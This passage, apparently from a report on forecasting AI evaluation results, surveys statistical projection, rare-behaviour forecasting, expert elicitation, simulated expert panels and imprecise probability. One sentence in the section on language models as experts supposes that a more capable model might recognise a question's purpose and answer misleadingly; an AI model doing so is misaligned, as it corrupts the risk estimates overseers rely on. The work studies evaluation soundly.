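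With only 20 tasks, the standard error of the pilot's logit is 1/√(20 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.49, so the forecast could easily be anywhere from 43% to 67%. The slope is also uncertain. The expected score is 43% if the slope is 0.08, like WeirdML's, and 65% if it is 0.21, like ARC-AGI's. Giving the same tasks to a second model of a different ability would help to estimate the slope. Choosing the pilot tasks at random also matters, because the first 20 tasks an institute finishes may well be the easy ones.

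### When the pilot finds no successes

If the model solves none of the 20 tasks, the calculation fails because the logit of zero is minus infinity. The forecaster learns from the pilot that the test is hard for that model, but very little about how hard. However, a model that fails a task once might still solve it one time in a hundred, and a forecaster can use that success rate if she can measure it.

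*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a new method of this kind for a safety problem. A developer might try a thousand or so queries on a model and never see a certain harmful behaviour. Users will send far more queries after release, and the developer wants to know whether the behaviour will appear then.

The researchers estimated how likely each query was to produce the behaviour, even if the query had not yet produced it. In most experiments they calculated this from the probabilities the model computes for a particular response. In others they sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query and counted how many showed the behaviour. They then used only the ten highest probabilities, because the riskiest queries account for much of the danger.

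Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among *n* queries. The method assumes that, for large *n*,

log(−log *Q*(*n*)) = *d* − *c* log *n*

where *c* and *d* are constants that come from fitting a straight line to the ten points. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, allows three shapes for the tail of a distribution under fairly general conditions. This line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel.

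In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor. For an invented example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives these first two rows:

| Number of queries | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻³, or 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2% |

The exponent shrinks by a quarter each time, from 4 to 3 to 2.25 to 1.69. The developer can therefore predict that some query will have a 2% chance of producing the behaviour, although the worst query in its own test had a 0.1% chance. Small probabilities also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is about a 63% chance that it will appear at least once.

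Jones and colleagues tested their method by forecasting the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries that asked for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 of them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of using just the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, the more dangerous mistake here, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

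The method requires later queries to be of the same kind as the tested ones, and they won't be if users change their approach after seeing how the model responds. The test must also be big enough to reach the tail of the distribution. The forecast is based on ten points, so a different sample of queries can change it noticeably. The researchers never checked the method on a set more than a thousand times larger than the test, while deployed models answer billions of queries.

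For the laboratory benchmark, the institute could run each of the 20 pilot tasks hundreds of times and estimate whether the model would ever solve any of the full 200. But ten tasks are half of the pilot, too many to count as a tail. The method also can't show how a better model will score, because it only forecasts what the same model will do with more queries.

### From release date to score

The question about the laboratory benchmark concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so the forecaster has to predict its ability too. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, where GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. A forecaster can extend that trend, but if she had done so in September 2024, she would have slightly underestimated the best models' ability over the following year, when developers began to release models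 trained to reason at length before they answer.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), from the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research and the MATS research programme, compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score from public information. The method they chose has two steps. It starts with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. As in chess, each model's rating depends on which opponents it beats.

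First, the researchers drew a straight line through the ratings of the best models over time, counting a model only if no earlier one had a higher rating. This line predicts the top rating on any future date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score, using every model with a score and assuming that the link between ability and score is the same for weak and strong models. To forecast next January's score, one reads that month's rating from the line and converts it with the curve.

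They backtested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted the results of each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The errors below are root mean square errors for the best models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
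|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Main component of benchmark scores | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The main component is the weighted mixture of scores that captures most of the differences between models, so it is another form of latent capability. It did best, but the researchers chose Elo ratings because almost all leading models have one, while many lack the benchmark scores needed to compute the main component. The difference between 8.2 and 9.5 is small for so few models. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, which leaves little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

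Forecasts published in February 2025 covered three harder benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, which consists of cybersecurity tasks; and RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research engineering and gives a score of 1 for matching human experts. The researchers made separate forecasts for their own simple test set-up and for the best publicly reported set-ups.

| Benchmark and set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Median date for a high score | 95% interval for the date |
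|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | 90% in January 2028 | |
| SWE-bench Verified, best public | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | 90% in June 2027 | |
| Cybench, best public | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The set-up changes the SWE-bench Verified forecast by 33 points. A single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 33% with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them mostly to models that predate the new reasoning methods.

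This approach requires less data, but its second step still requires scores on the target benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the researchers ran 17 models themselves. For RE-Bench they had results from only eight, and their interval for when models will match the experts spans almost eight years. Without any results, a forecaster cannot fit the curve and has to guess the benchmark's difficulty.

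### Costa's audit of the data

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but concluded that the records could not support the analysis he had planned. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose its 62 AI systems himself, so its percentages describe his sample and not the whole field.

He wanted to relate the computing power used in training to METR's time horizon. He found compute estimates for 43 systems and horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. Which figure was missing depended largely on whether a system's weights were openly available. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. Forecasters could therefore learn little from a trend through the seven about the models that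 interest them most.

This is a serious problem for forecasts that start from compute. It matters much less for Apollo's method, which needs only a release date and an Elo rating, or for Epoch's index, which uses only benchmark scores. Costa accepts that a forecast from release dates may be useful when compute figures are missing.

Costa's results on linking different versions of a test apply more widely. When METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1, he compared the seven systems that had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating new results to old ones had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a 16-fold increase on the old version becomes a 28-fold increase on the new one (17-fold to 47-fold across the interval). A forecaster could convert old results by multiplying them all by the same number only if the slope were 1. A trend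 that joins old and new results without allowing for this will have the wrong growth rate.

Costa calculated that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take roughly 23 to 31 systems with results on both versions. The two pairs of tests he studied had seven and six such systems. For the second pair, the general-knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 when he expressed scores as logits and 1.98 when he used plain logarithms. The choice of scale can thus double the apparent effect of changing tests. Logits suit scores that can't go below 0% or above 100%, but Costa points out that other scales do too.

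He also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks favour certain models, all 52 results may share the same error, and treating them as independent evidence would make a forecast look far more certain than it is.

### Can a forecast carry the uncertainty?

Defenders of projection can accept nearly all of this and reply that it is a reason to make forecasts wider, not to stop making them. Costa agrees that forecasting is possible, but asks forecasters to state which version of a test they mean, how they linked it to earlier versions, what set-up the model gets, what data is missing, how far their sources depend on each other and how they will check the forecast later.

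Epoch AI now routinely reports a 90% interval for each model's ability instead of a single value. Its calculation also allows for actual scores to differ from the expected score, by an amount that varies between benchmarks.

A forecaster can do the same by hand for the laboratory benchmark. Suppose she gives difficulties of 155, 165 and 175 probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The average expected score is 56%, but the website's question is whether the score will reach 60%. She also assumes that a score near the middle of the scale typically lands about 10 percentage points from its expected value. At a difficulty of 155 the model almost certainly reaches 60%, at 165 it does so about 40% of the time, and at 175 it almost never does:

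0.25 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% + 0.25 × 0% = 45%

This is the chance that the model could reach 60%, before she accounts for the chance that the developer never publishes the result. If a pilot then rules out a difficulty of 155, the other two difficulties keep their relative weights of two to one, and the chance of reaching 60% falls to about 27%. A forecaster who had assumed a difficulty of 165 from the start could not have used the pilot and would have said 40% both times.

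The calculation covers only the kinds of error she thought to include. It assumes that the benchmark measures the same general ability as other tests. If the benchmark depends on some skill that those tests don't measure, a wider spread of difficulties will only partly make up for that. The weights of 25%, 50% and 25% are also her judgment. She can't get them from scores on other tests, so she would have to get them from a pilot or from people who know how hard it is to work out why an experiment failed.

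## The view that the forecast should be built from causes and expert judgement

Some forecasters split the outcome into the steps that must happen first, ask specialists about each step, and calculate the overall probability from their answers. A biologist who investigates failed experiments every week may have a good idea of how hard the laboratory benchmark will be. Other people know whether the institute has the money to finish it, or how often the developer publishes disappointing results.

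### Splitting an outcome into steps

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. By 1966, according to the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, experts had realised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach its protective barriers. US regulators then had to argue that such accidents were possible but sufficiently unlikely. A study published in 1975 broke accidents down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. It drew intense criticism, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study stated its assumptions, so critics could dispute particular numbers instead of the whole conclusion.

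For the laboratory benchmark, suppose the question is whether anyone will publicly report a pass, meaning a score of at least 60%, by the end of the year. One way this could happen has four steps:

| Step | Who might know | Probability if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model exists | People who follow AI development | 90% |
| The developer runs the test on it | Staff at the institute and the developer | 70% |
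| The model passes | Biologists and people who test AI models | 60% |
| The developer publishes the result | People who know the developer's habits | 80% |

The chance that all four happen is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 30%

The forecaster can update one step without rethinking the others. If the institute announces a delay that halves the chance of the test being run, the forecast falls to 15%. She can also learn from steps that resolve separately. Even if the developer never runs the test, she will find out whether she was right about the model.

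She still has to decide how finely to split the outcome. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step. They leave out inessential steps and any that would count the same cause of failure twice. They also stop when splitting a step would add more error than it removes, which usually happens when data already exists for the whole step. For example, if the developer has published eight of its last ten results, she gains little by estimating separately whether its lawyers and its press office will approve the next one.

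Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert would notice bad numbers. They asked a cybersecurity specialist to review twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He argued that all three were wrong, which is encouraging, but he was the only reviewer in the test.

### When the steps affect each other

The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the developer publishes 80% of passes but only 30% of failures. If 60% of results are passes, it publishes 60% of all results (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). A forecaster who asks how often the developer publishes its results will be told 60%. If she uses that number for the last step instead of 80%, her forecast will be 23% rather than 30%.

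Steps can also share a cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that an AI model that is good at creating malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. If an attack requires both, multiplying the two average success rates will underestimate the risk. However, the number of possible links grows quickly, from ten pairs among five steps to 45 among ten. Most current risk models assume the steps are independent. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the modellers defended this choice by saying that experts would have to estimate the links too, and that it was unclear whether the benefit would be worth the extra work.

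A forecaster can also go wrong by leaving out a route. In the example, outside researchers might test the model and publish the result themselves. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they would do so in time if the model exists and is good enough to pass. Their route alone then has a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 22%. The usual formula for two independent routes is one minus the chance that both fail:

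1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.22) = 45%

But the routes aren't independent, because both require the same model to exist and to be good enough. If those two steps count only once, and the developer and the outside researchers act independently, the answer is

0.9 × 0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.4)] = 40%

The forecast is 30% if she forgets the outside researchers, 45% if she treats the routes as independent, and 40% if she does neither.

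There may be further routes that nobody has thought of. Risk modellers can add a "leak" term for these, which is the chance that the outcome happens in some way the model doesn't include. A leak of 5% would raise the forecast from 40% to 43%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. Jackson and colleagues report the concern that many current estimates of AI risk are lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen.

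### Long chains

Long chains of steps make high confidence almost impossible. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a small fragment of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The fragment's conclusion was that a company would detect any new kind of AI-enabled cyber attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Seven parts of the fragment needed a probability estimate, and the conclusion required all seven to hold.

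If the parts are independent and each has probability *p*, the conclusion has probability *p*⁷. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, *p* must be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues also used a more cautious calculation that adds up the doubts about each part:

confidence ≥ 1 − 7 × (1 − *p*)

This also requires about 99.3% confidence, and the bound holds even if the parts depend on each other. The researchers expected this to be very hard to justify, especially for parts that involve predicting the future, such as whether executives would really shut down a profitable system.

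Dependence between the parts matters more when confidence in each part is lower. If each part has a probability of 95%, the conclusion has a probability of 70% when the parts are independent. It could be as low as 65% if no two parts ever fail together, or as high as 95% if they always do.

A more thorough argument can therefore look weaker than a careless one. Each uncertain claim it adds lowers the overall probability, even if the shorter argument relies on the same claim without stating it. The same can happen to a forecast if an expert is reluctant to go above 95% for any step, since every extra step then lowers the overall probability.

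### Why a longer list can raise an estimate

The opposite problem arises when the parts are different ways for something to happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself. A more detailed description usually brings more possibilities to mind, so people tend, for example, to give a higher probability to death from "traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" than to death from "an accident", although the two mean the same thing.

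Tversky and Koehler found that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to about 100%, but with more than two, the total is typically higher. To rule out the explanation that people take a detailed list as a hint that the listed causes are likely, the researchers asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the person's own phone number. The digits were clearly arbitrary, but the estimates still added up to more than 100%.

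In the original four-step example, there are four points at which the chain could first break:

| Reason for no published pass | Probability from the chain | Invented answers to separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| No capable model exists | 10% | 15% |
| The developer doesn't run the test | 27% | 35% |
| The model fails | 25% | 35% |
| The developer doesn't publish the pass | 8% | 15% |
| Total | 70% | 100% |

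None of the answers in the last column looks absurd, but they add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a pass. If the forecaster also asks directly for the chance of a pass and is told 30%, the total is 130% and she will notice the problem. Scaling the answers down to total 100% would cut the chance of a pass to 23%, so it is better to show the experts the total and let them revise. It may also help to ask how many of 100 similar tests would end this way, because Tversky and Koehler found a weaker effect for frequencies than for probabilities.

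More detail doesn't always raise an estimate. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below 100%. In other experiments, people gave a lower probability when untypical examples were listed than when they saw only the general description. The forecaster therefore can't correct for the effect by reducing every total by a fixed amount.

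### Delphi and IDEA

Expert elicitation also needs rules for how the specialists work together. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior or confident person can sway everyone else. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and it keeps the experts' answers anonymous:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with written reasons, without seeing anyone else's.
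2. A facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and the main arguments, without names.
3. The experts revise their estimates.
4. The facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle down or the planned number of rounds is over.

*The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*, a 2015 review, identifies reduced social pressure as a major strength of the method. But final agreement doesn't prove that the group is right, since experts may move towards the average simply because they have seen it.

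Delphi is also slow and can be expensive. Experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour, and a three-round study typically takes three to four months (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). By then the developer may have released another model. Researchers still use the method for AI on a large scale. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) ran three rounds with 272 experts, who rated 24 risks.

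The IDEA protocol is a modified form of Delphi whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make private estimates, discuss the differences, and then make a second set of private estimates, which the facilitator combines. The experts don't have to reach agreement in the discussion.

For each quantity, an expert gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. For example, a biologist might expect a model to score 55% on the laboratory benchmark and be 60% confident that the score will fall between 40% and 70%. To compare her answer with other people's, the facilitator can widen her range to a standard 90% range by multiplying the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 32.5% to 77.5%.

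In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on questions about natural resource management. The pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individual experts, and discussion improved both. Discussion also helped to remove ambiguous wording, which is common even in questions about a very narrow step. In the laboratory example, one biologist might assume that the model can search the internet while another assumes it can't. Averaging their first estimates would combine answers to two different questions.

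AI researchers have since used IDEA to ask what would follow if a model could solve certain Cybench tasks. Murray and colleagues had superforecasters question the specialists' reasons during the discussion. Experts could need up to a month of part-time work to complete a single risk model.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Averaging the final estimates gives every expert the same influence. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

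For each question, an expert gives three values. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. Over many questions, the truth should therefore fall into the four resulting bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Suppose two experts answer ten questions:

| | Below lowest value | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above highest value | Calibration score |
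|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 |

The calibration score comes from a statistical test. With *N* questions, observed shares *s* and expected shares *p*, the organisers calculate

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistic is 1.5 for expert A and 10.6 for expert B. If an expert's stated probabilities were exactly right, she would still do at least as badly as A about 68% of the time through bad luck, but as badly as B only 1.4% of the time.

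The organisers also give each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by making every range very wide. They multiply the information score by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. If the information scores are 1.0 for A and 1.7 for B, the weights are 0.68 and about 0.024, so A gets 97% of the total weight. The organisers can also set a minimum calibration score, and a minimum of 0.05 would exclude B.

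*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared this method with equal weights in 33 studies. It repeatedly set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 studies. The comparison used only test questions, so it shows that the method works for the questions that mattered to the organisers only if those questions were similar to the test questions.

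For a new kind of evaluation, similar questions are hard to find. Questions about models' scores on other benchmarks may favour AI specialists, who may already know the published results. A biologist who doesn't know them might get a low weight, even though the panel needs her knowledge of experiments. Questions about biology don't test whether someone can predict what a model will do. The organisers could ask about results due in the next few weeks, but there may be too few, and they may all depend on the same new model.

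The best questions for testing the experts on the laboratory benchmark might come from its pilot. The institute could keep the pilot results secret and ask the experts how often several existing models solved each task. This would test the right kind of knowledge, but it wouldn't show who can predict what a model that doesn't exist yet will be able to do, and it isn't possible if the benchmark is only a plan.

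### Language models in place of experts

Since panels of people are slow and expensive, some researchers have used language models as the experts. Barrett and colleagues built a Delphi panel from 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, divided among 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, and later rounds included a summary of the previous answers. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

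The final forecast gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds. Unlike Cooke's method, this rewards consistency rather than accuracy, so a copy that gave the same wrong answer every time would have had great influence.

The researchers tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions had already resolved, but they had appeared online after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus community, even though the community sometimes had more than six months of extra news. That is, the panel's probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But calibration is only part of accuracy. If 35% of the events happened, someone who said "35%" every time would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events were more likely. The questions also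 covered general news, so the test gives little evidence about technical forecasts.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about the cyber safety case was justified. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. Each estimate varied little over ten runs, but that doesn't show it was accurate.

Lorenz and Fritz came closer to forecasting evaluation results. They hid one score at a time on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other scores. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other AI agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

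The panels needed other results from the same benchmark, as do the methods that fill gaps in a table of scores. Their predictions also depended heavily on the identities of the AI agents. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the agents' names, a description of the benchmark barely improved the predictions, which suggests that it would be hard to forecast a new test from its description alone. The simulated experts were also overconfident, as their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

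Giving one model several roles adds little variety to its forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz found that, on questions about ransomware, forecasts from different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, and by only 0.5 after they had seen a summary. Forecasts from the same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Agreement among five "experts" played by a single model is therefore little better evidence than one opinion, and a forecaster would learn more by asking several models.

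Simulated panels often agree with human ones. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But the simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI model that could solve harder tasks, whereas the human experts always gave a higher one.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered human specialists the most valid source of estimates, though some thought superforecasters could do as well on certain questions. Few people know both AI and a field such as biology well. Simulated experts are cheap and always available, and they can repeat the whole exercise whenever a new model comes out.

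Jackson and colleagues also set out several objections. Language models are biased towards subjects that are common in their training data, and different models give different answers. Agreement with human experts is weak evidence when human panels disagree with each other. Using language models to judge how capable or dangerous language models are also risks circularity. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the question and give a misleading answer. Policymakers may distrust the result even if it is accurate.

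They recommend combining simulated estimates with human oversight, and checking parts of a risk model against uplift trials, such as those with novice hackers. Murray and colleagues hope to register their predictions before such trials begin, so that nobody can adjust a forecast after seeing the results.

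## The view that no single probability is justified

Base rates, projections and expert panels can produce an exact probability for the laboratory benchmark, but only after someone guesses how relevant each reference class is or how hard the tasks are. Some economists and philosophers think that a forecaster with so little evidence shouldn't give a single number, because doing so would mean claiming knowledge that nobody has.

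### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight described three kinds of probability. A gambler can work out the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of the die. An insurer has to work out the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to extend his factory can't do either, because there are too few similar cases to count, so he has to rely on an estimate. Economists use "risk" for chances someone can measure and "Knightian uncertainty" for chances nobody can. Knight cared about the difference because a business can pool measurable risks and treat the losses as a fixed cost. He thought profit came from the uncertainty that remained.

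Knight conceded that business people do estimate such chances, and that their actions depend on how far they trust the estimates. He also wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so a loose enough definition of similarity will always produce a class of similar cases. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite the related argument that every event is unique in some way. Knight suggested using a person's earlier judgements as the class. A forecaster who has been right about many different things has some grounds for trusting her next estimate, but few people have that kind of record on new AI evaluations.

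The historical survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* begins with John Maynard Keynes, who argued in the same year that some probabilities have no numerical value. He thought that people sometimes can't even compare two probabilities. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely. A forecaster might know that the developer's models do well on biology exams and that biologists find the laboratory tasks baffling. Keynes would not have assumed that these two facts together must yield an exact probability.

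### Equal ignorance, different answers

The principle of indifference assigns the same probability to each possibility when nothing favours one over another, so a coin of unknown bias has a 50% chance of landing heads.

The rule can give conflicting answers when there are several ways to measure the same thing. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes of unknown size. Suppose the sides can be up to 1 metre long. If a forecaster treats all lengths as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the next cube's sides are half a metre or less. But a cube with half-metre sides has a volume of an eighth of a cubic metre, so if she treats all volumes as equally likely, the chance of the same outcome is 12.5%.

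A test score has the same problem. Suppose the laboratory tasks take a specialist between 1 and 32 hours, with 40 of the 200 tasks in each doubling (1 to 2 hours, 2 to 4, and so on). Suppose also that a model solves every task up to a certain length and none longer. To score 60%, it must solve the tasks that take up to 8 hours.

| Ignorance spread evenly over | Range | Needed to score 60% | Probability |
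|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 0% to 100% | 60% or more | 40% |
| The longest task the model can solve | 1 to 32 hours | 8 hours or more | 77% |
| How many tasks of that length a specialist finishes in 32 hours | 1 to 32 | 4 or fewer | 10% |

Each row describes the same model and the same test. Laplace's rule had a similar problem on launch day, when it gave 50% or 91% depending on what counted as a trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a real example from climate science. The longer ice stays in a cloud, the more slowly it falls, so a probability distribution that is uniform over the time is not uniform over the speed.

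The philosopher Jon Williamson replies that the choice of description already contains evidence. A forecaster might spread her probability evenly over doublings of task length because models' time horizons have grown by doubling, which gives 40% again in this example. But then she is using what she knows about AI progress, and the principle was supposed to work without that knowledge.

### A set of probabilities

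A forecaster can instead keep every probability that fits her evidence and report the lowest and highest, which are 10% and 77% in the table. This approach is called imprecise probability. The encyclopedia compares this set of probabilities to a committee in which each member holds one exact opinion. When new evidence arrives, every member updates in the ordinary way, and the range changes accordingly.

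A range for a probability is different from a range for a score. A test result can contradict the claim that "the model will probably score between 40% and 70%", whereas "the chance of a pass is between 10% and 77%" is a claim about how much the evidence supports a pass.

Exact probabilities for the parts of an argument can also leave a range for its conclusion. In the seven-part safety case, each part had a probability of 95%, but the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 65% to 95%, depending on how the parts were related. A forecaster who does not know how they are related can only report that range.

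A range can also show how much experts disagree. Suppose two experts agree that two steps are independent, but one gives each step a chance of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for both steps together are 11% and 44%. If a forecast reports only the average, 28%, readers can't see how far apart the experts are.

A range of probabilities can show how much evidence supports a forecast. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses might say 50%, and so might someone who has never seen it tossed. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows in how much each person revises their forecast after new evidence. If the next toss lands heads, Laplace's rule has the first person move to only 50.5% and the second to 67%. A range can also be wide despite plenty of evidence, as when two reliable witnesses contradict each other.

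### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people make choices that no single set of probabilities can explain. In EconPort's version, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A correct bet on the colour of the next ball pays $100.

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but many of them also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black. Adding yellow to both sides can't reverse that order, so the second choice contradicts the first.

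The choices make sense if the chance of black is a range from 0 to 2/3. Someone who compares the worst cases picks the bet with known odds both times. She prefers red, with a chance of 1/3, to black, whose chance might be 0. She also prefers "black or yellow", with a chance of 2/3, to "red or yellow", whose chance might be only 1/3.

Not everyone accepts that such choices are rational, and some experiments suggest they are less common than usually assumed. People may also make them because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has fixed the mixture. That suspicion would be reasonable for a bet on a developer's published score, because the developer decides which scores to publish.

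### Deciding with a range

In an invented example, a developer can build safeguards now for $1 million. If it waits and the model then scores 60%, the delay will cost it $5 million. The expected cost of waiting is $5 million times the probability of that score, so building now is cheaper if the probability is above 20%.

Every member of the committee would build if the range were 25% to 50%, and wait if it were 5% to 15%. With a range of 10% to 77%, they disagree, and the developer needs another rule. If it compares worst cases, it builds, because waiting could have an expected cost of $3.85 million. A more permissive rule allows either choice, since each is best for some probability in the range. The worst-case rule gives the most pessimistic member complete control, so a forecaster can reverse the decision just by raising the top of a range from 15% to 25%.

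The philosopher Adam Elga argued that using ranges of probabilities allows foolish choices. Suppose someone is offered two bets in a row on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the opposite. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. But if the chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, the expected value of each bet could be anything from −$10 to $15, and a cautious person might refuse both. Elga originally claimed that no decision rule for ranges could forbid this, but later acknowledged that some can. Other philosophers see nothing wrong with a rule that permits refusing both.

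Supporters of exact probabilities also argue that every decision implies a view about the odds. The developer that builds safeguards for $1 million acts as if the probability is above 20%. If it would refuse to pay $2 million for them, it acts as if the probability is below 40%. With enough choices like these, the implied range becomes narrow. The philosopher Mark Kaplan answers that having to name a number doesn't give someone a reason to believe it. And a developer facing only the first choice just has to decide whether the probability is above or below 20%.

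### Learning and scoring

A forecaster who starts with a range of 0% to 100% can never narrow it by updating on evidence. If she sees a pilot result that is three times as likely if the model will pass as if it will fail, the limits stay at 0% and 100%. If she starts with 10% to 90%, the same result moves the range to 25% to 96%, and two more results of the same strength move it to 75% to 99.6%. She therefore has to rule out the extremes at the start, but choosing 10% rather than 5% as the lower limit is the kind of guess the range was meant to avoid.

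Scoring is harder still. For a single probability, the Brier score rewards an honest report, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no numerical score for ranges can be strictly proper. The obvious ways to adapt the Brier score all fail:

- If the organisers use the best probability in the range, a forecaster who always says "0% to 100%" gets a perfect score.
- If they use the midpoint, the width makes no difference.
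- If they use the worst probability, a forecaster never does worse by replacing her range with a single number inside it.

Organisers can still check ranges across many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a range of 20% to 40% for each of a hundred independent events and 70 of them happen, something is wrong with her ranges. A range of 0% to 100% can't be tested this way because it is consistent with every result.

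### The evidence on rounding

If exact probabilities contain no information beyond a rough impression, rounding them should not make them less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much the Brier scores got worse.

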